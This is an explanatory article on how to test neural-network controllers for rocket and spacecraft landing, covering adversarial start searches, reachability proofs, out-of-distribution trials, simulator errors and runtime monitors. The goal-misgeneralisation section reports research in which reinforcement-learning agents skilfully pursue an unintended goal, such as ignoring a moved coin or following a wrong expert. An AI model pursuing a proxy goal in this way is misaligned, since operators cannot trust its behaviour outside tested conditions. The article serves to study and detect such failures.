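where $S$ is the permitted range of starts. A simple search runs a few hundred random starts, keeps the worst, tries small variations on them and repeats. More elaborate methods fit a statistical model to the results and use it to choose the next start, or train a second policy to choose the disturbances during the flight. The result is a bad start and the disturbances that went with it.

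The search can get stuck on a start that is worse than its neighbours but far from the worst overall, so it makes sense to repeat it from different places. A narrow failing region such as the 0.1 m strip is harder to find. If the scores don't get worse near it, the optimiser will find it only by luck.

A search over gusts also needs limits, because any rocket will crash if the wind is strong enough. Delecki and colleagues describe adaptive stress testing, which includes the probability of the disturbances in the score and so looks for the most likely failure.

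The simplest search is to rerun the starting conditions that led to failure during training. For a typical humanoid policy, Uesato and colleagues found a failure this way after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 110,000 with random sampling. But one of their five policies had learned to handle all the starting conditions it had previously failed on, so this search could not find its remaining failures.

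A search that finds no failures gives no upper bound on the failure rate, however many episodes it used. The binomial bounds require independent draws from $D$, but an optimiser uses earlier results to choose each start. The tester therefore needs a separate random batch to bound the failure rate.

### Covering every start with reachability analysis

Reachability analysis works with a whole set of starts, such as a box of positions and speeds, instead of individual ones. It calculates a set that contains every command the network could give from anywhere in the box, then a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach by the next control step, and repeats both calculations for each later step. If the final set lies entirely within the landing limits, the policy lands safely from every start in the box, which rules out any failing strip that a random batch could miss. This guarantee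 holds only for the equations in the analysis, including whatever limits they place on the wind.

The calculated sets usually have to be larger than the true ones, because exact sets quickly become too complicated to store. Suppose a rocket is between 100 and 110 m up and falling at 10 to 12 m/s, and the highest rockets are also the fastest. After one second at constant speed, the true heights run from 90 to 98 m. A box that records only the two ranges also includes low, fast rockets and high, slow ones, so its heights run from 88 to 100 m. These errors can build up over many steps. If unnecessary growth adds just 1% to the width at each step, the set will be about 18,000 times too wide after 985 decisions, the average number in a disturbance-free landing. A good controller offsets some of this growth by pulling trajectories together, and better set descriptions reduce it by keeping track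 of how the variables are related.

A failed analysis therefore doesn't mean the policy is unsafe. *POLAR-Express* (2023), which presents a reachability tool for neural controllers, lists four outcomes for a test: the tool proves the property, disproves it, produces a set too large to decide either way, or stops with an error such as running out of memory. In one of its test problems, a spacecraft docking in two dimensions must keep its speed below a safe limit for 120 control steps. Another uses a network that picks from a fixed list of commands, as the landing policies do. That problem runs for 30 control steps, and its starting set is only 0.025 units wide in two directions, with no variation in the other variables, whereas starting distances in the landing studies span 500 units.

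Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, avoided following the sets through time. They trained a second network, $V$, to act as a certificate for a spacecraft docking controller, and used a solver to check three conditions:

- $V$ is at most $\beta$ at every permitted start.
- Wherever $V$ is at most $\beta$ and the spacecraft has not yet docked, the next control step lowers $V$ by at least $\varepsilon$.
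- $V$ is at least $\alpha$, a number larger than $\beta$, in every unsafe state.

From any permitted start, $V$ begins at or below $\beta$ and keeps falling, so the spacecraft can never enter an unsafe state. Because $V$ has a minimum, it can't fall forever, so the spacecraft must eventually dock. The solver only has to check one control step from each state, which avoids copying the network for every step of the flight. To cover larger regions, Mandal and colleagues also train a sequence of certificates that together lead to the goal.

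*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes as state of the art proofs that a two-dimensional docking network docks the spacecraft and respects a speed limit along the way. No number of random episodes could establish this. The paper also notes that these proofs show the limits of current methods, which work for small observation and action spaces and fairly simple dynamics. Position and velocity in a plane take only four numbers, whereas the landing policies take 29 inputs.

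The more recent *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) tries to handle larger networks. According to the paper, older certificates either track every neuron, which takes too much computation for large networks, or replace the whole network with a single bound on how strongly it amplifies changes, which often proves nothing useful. The new method bounds how far a change in the disturbances can change the vehicle's behaviour, and the size of its main calculation depends only on the network's last two layers. But it assumes that the vehicle follows linear equations, with any departures from them inside known limits, and a rocket that tilts, burns fuel and meets air resistance over a long flight would be hard to describe that way.

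Even a partial proof can reduce the number of random episodes a test needs. If an analysis proves that the policy lands from every start in a set with 90% of the probability under $D$, the tester can draw every episode from the remaining 10%. About 300,000 episodes without a failure would then support a limit of one failure in a million under $D$, which would otherwise take 3 million.

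## Starts outside the training range and errors in the simulator

Random tests, searches and proofs all describe how a policy behaves in one simulator and from one set of starting states. A real rocket may start outside that set, and its physics will differ from the simulator's.

### Two policies with the same test results

Suppose two policies, A and B, give the same command for every observation that can occur in an episode drawn from $D$. Given the same start and disturbances, they follow the same path to the same touchdown, so their failure rates, percentiles and worst landings are identical however many episodes are run. But they can give completely different commands for observations that never occur under $D$. From starts outside $D$, A might always land and B always crash, and the test results would not reveal this difference. Fresh seeds and reweighting don't help, because both stay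 within $D$.

For example, suppose the landing pad never moves during training or testing, and a network receives the rocket's map coordinates and a camera image of the ground. Policy A steers towards the pad in the image, while policy B ignores the image and steers towards the pad's usual map position. Both pass the same tests. If the operator then moves the pad 500 m east, B will still make a soft, upright landing, but at the old site.

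In both October 2026 landing studies, Chowdhury and Joshi keep the pad at the origin of the coordinate system. Their policies have no camera and depend on coordinates, so flight software for another site would have to subtract the pad's position before passing the coordinates to the network. In the test batches, that step would always subtract zero, so a programmer could leave it out and still get the same 100,000 landings.

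### Learning the wrong goal

Trained networks sometimes pursue the wrong one of two goals that coincide in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on simple video games. In one game, CoinRun, the character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

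The game generates a new layout for each training level. The agent learned to handle obstacles from these varied layouts but did not learn to look for the coin, because the coin was always at the end. Similarly, a batch of landings can vary eight features of the starting state and still not show what happens when the pad moves.

The formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One averages over possible goals and gives the path a probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$. The other averages over policies without any goal and gives it $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low in the new environment but, on average,

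$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) illustrates the distinction with an agent that must visit coloured spheres in the right order and can follow an expert that knows the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost skill and got stuck. When they replaced the expert with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it competently and kept collecting penalties. A landing test that records only pass or fail would count both kinds of failure as missed pads. Touchdown positions can distinguish them, because a policy with the wrong goal may land cleanly in the same wrong place every time.

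Success rates in new conditions can also be misleading without a baseline, since an agent can reach the right place by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. A third agent, which had also learned from images of the new levels without receiving any reward there, got it in 71.70%. For a lander, a useful baseline is a policy that always flies to the old pad position. If the tester moves the pad only a few metres, this baseline will often pass.

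The obvious remedy is to train on more varied episodes. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. They also tested a maze game in which the agent had to find a piece of cheese. As they widened the region containing the cheese step by step, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The amount of variation needed may therefore depend on the task.

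One reason is that training maximises an average, which rare failures barely change. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead minimises the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable reward in an environment and the reward the policy gets. Under this objective, a failure doesn't get less weight because it is rare. The paper shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary randomisation, although they didn't always find the policy that the theory describes. They also can't help if the training environments never include a moved pad.

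Earlier training can also influence what a policy does in new situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some agents then trained on a second object. The researchers tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects in new mazes, recording which object each agent reached first over 100 episodes per pair. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the more popular one in about 90% of pairs not used to fit the scores. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

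Both landing policies first learned to hover, and a tenth of the episodes in their last training stage still rewarded hovering, from starts that overlapped with those of the landing task. None of the network's 29 inputs identifies the task, so training rewarded both hovering and landing in the same situations. The policies favored landing in the test batches, but those batches don't show what would happen from unfamiliar starts. Evidence from mazes can't settle this because mazes are too different from rockets. A tester could easily check by running starts outside the training range and looking for rockets that hover.

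### Tests beyond the training conditions

Gaudet and Furfaro (2021), in *Integrated Guidance and Control for Lunar Landing using a Stabilized Seeker*, tested a simulated Moon lander in its training conditions and then changed one condition at a time. The lander starts about 2 km up and has to switch to a new landing site four times on the way down. A landing succeeds if it is within 10 m of the site, slower than 2 m/s, nearly vertical and upright, and rotating slowly. Each row covers 5,000 episodes:

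| Condition changed | Training | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Same as training | 98.0% |
| Engine strength | All four engines work normally | In half the episodes, one engine loses up to 30% of its thrust | 95.1% |
| Starting mass | 1,900 to 2,000 kg | 1,755 to 2,145 kg | 97.5% |
| Moments of inertia | Shifted by up to 10 kg m² | Shifted by up to 30 kg m² | 96.1% |

Gaudet and Furfaro conclude that the policy generalised well, and success stayed above 95%. But the failure rate in the engine test rose from 2.0% to 4.9%, even though half of the episodes had no fault. If those episodes failed at the usual 2.0%, the episodes with a fault failed about 7.8% of the time, nearly four times as often.

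In the mass test, the simulator probably let some landers burn more fuel than they carried. The lander carries 200 kg of fuel and used 186 kg on average in the training conditions. Fuel use rises roughly in proportion to mass, so the heaviest landers would need about 205 kg, and about an eighth of the landers in the test would need more than 200 kg. Only 2.5% of the landings failed, so most of these heavy landers must have counted as successes. The pass conditions don't include fuel use, an omission that matters a great deal outside the training range, though it hardly mattered within it.

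The inertia result is harder to explain. The lander's moments of inertia are roughly 2,000 to 3,100 kg m², so the wider range changes them by only about 1% more than in training. Burning fuel changes them by more than 9% in every flight, and the mass test changed them by up to 10% from the start with less effect on success. Yet the drop in success from 98.0% to 96.1% is more than five standard errors, too large to be sampling error. Another difference between the tests may have caused it, so the result is weak evidence about inertia.

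Holt, Origer and Izzo (2025), in *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks*, compared two ways of training a controller. One network learned by imitation, copying the commands in hundreds of thousands of optimal trajectories. The other learned by trial and error with PPO. The researchers flew both 200 times with each of four kinds of random error, using the same errors for both. The table gives the percentage of flights that met the limits on final position and velocity, with imitation first and reinforcement learning second:

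| Destination | Errors in the starting state | Missed thrust | Navigation errors | Thrust errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular orbit around the Sun | 100 / 100 | 98.5 / 93 | 98 / 100 | 84.5 / 98.5 |
| Mars | 4 / 100 | 2.5 / 93.5 | 7.5 / 100 | 0.5 / 87 |
| Asteroid Psyche | 22 / 100 | 64.5 / 92.5 | 82 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Comet 67P | 100 / 100 | 19 / 96 | 0 / 74.5 | 100 / 100 |

Imitation can fail badly because the network trains only on good trajectories. A small error takes the spacecraft to a state slightly outside the examples, where training did not determine the command. A poor command then takes it further away, and the errors accumulate. Holt and colleagues report that navigation errors pushed the comet lander well outside the trajectories it had trained on.

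But the 0% result for the comet isn't clear evidence of this. Even without errors, the imitation network missed the landing site by 102 m, well over the 5 m limit. Yet it succeeded in all 200 flights with errors of up to 4.5 km in each coordinate of the starting position. Holt and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The Mars results have a similar weakness, because the imitation network arrived at about 1,500 m/s relative to the planet in an error-free flight, above the limit of 1,000 m/s. With navigation errors, it reached the required distance from Mars in every flight but was almost always too fast.

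Psyche is the fairest test of the four. Without thrust errors, both networks met the limits there. With thrust errors of up to 5%, the imitation network failed in all 200 flights and the PPO network succeeded in all 200. But PPO had trained on random starting states and randomly varied commands, which resemble thrust errors, so these conditions were more familiar to it than to the imitation network. The result is better evidence for training on disturbed flights than for reinforcement learning itself. Holt and colleagues suggest adding more trajectories to the imitation data, which would help to separate the two explanations.

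### When one controller hands over to another

Many landings use one controller for the approach and another for the final descent. The end states of the first are then the starting states of the second. If the approach fails with probability $f_1$ and otherwise delivers the lander with a distribution of states $H$, the whole landing fails with probability

$$f_1 + (1-f_1)\,p_2(H),$$

where $p_2(H)$ is the failure rate of the descent controller from those states. Changing the approach controller changes $H$, so it can change $p_2(H)$ even if nobody touches the descent controller.

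Suppose the descent controller never fails when it takes over at less than 1.5 m/s and fails 4% of the time between 1.5 and 2 m/s. A test with takeover speeds spread evenly from 0 to 2 m/s gives a failure rate of 1%. An engineer then retrains the approach controller to save fuel, and it now always arrives at 1.5 to 2 m/s. The descent controller will now fail 4% of the time, although its test report is unchanged. If the new approach controller arrives at 2.1 m/s, the old test sets no limit on the failure rate.

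Gaudet and Furfaro's Moon lander uses one network to fly down to 5 m above the site and another to handle the touchdown. To train the second network, they ran the trained first network 5,000 times and drew starting states from its final states. This matches training to the real handover much better than a guessed range would. But the second network trained for 300,000 episodes, so it saw each handover about 60 times on average, and a kind of handover that occurs once in 5,000 flights had a 37% chance of being missing from the set. The set also no longer matched the handovers in the engine test, because a weak engine affects the approach as well as the touchdown. Recording the state at each handover would have shown whether the extra failures began in the first phase or the second.

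A tester can deal with this by rerunning the whole chain after any change to an earlier phase. A team that wants to develop the phases separately can instead agree on a handover range, test the descent controller throughout it, and count any approach that ends outside it as a failure. The October 2026 policies avoid an internal handover because one network flies the whole way. But their starting ranges still represent the end of an earlier flight phase, and a real booster might deliver the rocket differently.

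### Errors that training and testing share

A test in the training simulator estimates the failure rate under the simulator's physics. If the simulator gets drag wrong, the policy is trained and tested with the same error, so its landings look good. Training can even make a policy depend on an error, because the algorithm reinforces whatever earns reward in the simulator.

For example, the engine in the disturbance-free study responds instantly. Each frame of thrust changes the rocket's speed by 0.02 units per frame, and the average landing has a downward speed of 0.1057. Suppose a real engine started three frames late, a twentieth of a second, in the last burn before touchdown. Without time to correct, the rocket would land at

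$$0.1057 + 3 \times 0.02 \approx 0.166,$$

which is above the limit of 0.15. None of the 100,000 test episodes includes such a delay, so the batch can't reveal the problem.

In the weather study, Chowdhury and Joshi simulate slow engines and command delays of up to two frames. Varying a quantity this way protects against errors in its value if the true value is within the range, but not against effects the simulator leaves out, such as fuel sloshing in the tank, which doesn't appear in the published equations of either study.

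The European Mars lander Schiaparelli was lost in October 2016 partly because of wrong assumptions in a simulation. It had a conventional controller, so its loss isn't evidence about neural networks. According to the European Space Agency's inquiry, the lander swung much more violently under its parachute than the models had predicted. A rotation sensor reached its maximum reading and stayed there longer than expected, which gave the navigation software a badly wrong estimate of the lander's orientation. The software then calculated an altitude below ground level, released the parachute early and shut down the thrusters after a few seconds, and the lander fell from about 3.7 km. The inquiry listed insufficient allowance for uncertainty in the parachute model among the root causes. More runs of the same simulation would still have underestimated the swing.

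Flight tests of learned spacecraft controllers are recent. In May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory used a PPO policy to steer Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station. The team had trained the policy in simulation with varied target positions and mass distributions, then tested it on the ground. In October 2025, a team at the University of Würzburg tested a neural controller, trained entirely in simulation, on a small satellite called InnoCube. The controller turned the satellite to point in a chosen direction. The team compared this controller with the satellite's conventional one and examined how the real satellite differed from the simulated one.

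These flights show that a policy trained in a simulator can work outside it. But they are weak evidence about landing, because a free-flying robot or a satellite can usually correct a poor command later, while a rocket near the ground has only seconds to do so. The samples are also small. Even ten successes in ten independent manoeuvres would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

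### What the remedies establish

A policy may have learned a goal that matches the intended one only under training conditions. To check for this, a tester can list everything that never varied in training, such as the pad's position, its height above the surrounding ground, or the strength of gravity, and then change each in turn. A policy that has learned the wrong goal will often fail almost every time after such a change, so a hundred episodes with a moved pad can reveal an error that a million ordinary episodes would miss.

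For quantities that did vary, the tester can widen one range at a time and record where the failure rate starts to rise. In the weather study, the tester could raise the severity beyond 1 in steps of 0.1. This gives a safety margin in each direction, with the usual confidence bound at each step. It doesn't cover combinations, since a policy might tolerate 20% more wind or 20% less thrust but not both. Chowdhury and Joshi propose tests on combinations and severities held back from training. The pass conditions also need rechecking at each step, as the fuel problem in the lunar study shows.

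A second simulator can reveal errors in the first. Ideally, another team writes it from the physics without copying code, and both teams run the policy from the same starts. If a landing succeeds in one simulator and fails in the other, at least one of them is wrong, and comparing the two flights step by step will show where they first differ. Agreement makes a programming error less likely, but it can't reveal errors in data that both teams used, such as drag measurements.

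Hardware tests replace some of these shared assumptions with measurements. Running the policy on the real flight computer, connected to a simulated rocket, reveals delays and rounding errors, and firing the real engine shows how quickly it starts. Chowdhury and Joshi recommend both hardware tests and calibration against vehicle data. Neither includes the whole flight, and the parts that remain simulated can still be wrong.

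Flight tests are too few to establish a low failure rate, but they are a strong check on the simulator. Suppose a real rocket lands faster than every one of 100,000 simulated landings. If the simulator were right and the real flight came from the same distribution, this would have about a one in 100,000 chance of happening. One flight can therefore reveal an error in the simulator, but confirming that the simulator is right takes more than one successful landing. Comparing acceleration and rotation throughout the flight is more informative than comparing touchdowns alone, because errors can cancel out by the end.

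The last remedy is to restrict the policy to a stated operating range, with a monitor that detects when the vehicle leaves it and a fallback that takes over. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency calls this range the operational design domain and asks developers to define it and to check during operation that inputs stay inside it. That edition covered supervised and unsupervised learning but left reinforcement learning for later.

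A monitor that checks each input separately will miss unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as strong turbulence in light wind. It also can't check what the vehicle doesn't measure. The weather policy has no wind reading, so its monitor would need a wind sensor or have to infer the wind from the rocket's drift. Even if the monitor wrongly triggers at only one decision in 100,000, it will interrupt about 1% of flights that last 985 decisions.

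The fallback also needs time to work. In the disturbance-free simulator, a rocket descending at 1.5 units per frame, about the fastest start in the full landing task, can decelerate at no more than 0.013 units per frame squared. Even if it is upright and its engine responds instantly, it needs

$$\frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 0.013} \approx 87 \text{ units}$$

of height to stop. An alarm at 50 units comes too late.

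With these limits in mind, a tester can estimate how much the monitor helps. Suppose 1% of flights leave the operating range, the monitor catches 95% of them, and the fallback fails in 10% of the flights it takes over. If every missed excursion ends in a crash, these flights contribute

$$0.01 \times (0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.10) \approx 0.15\%$$

to the overall failure rate, compared with 1% if the policy had no monitor and crashed every time it left the range. The 10% figure needs its own test, because the fallback always takes over when the flight is already in trouble. Its test batch should therefore start from the states in which the monitor triggers, not from the comfortable starts on which the engineer may have designed it.
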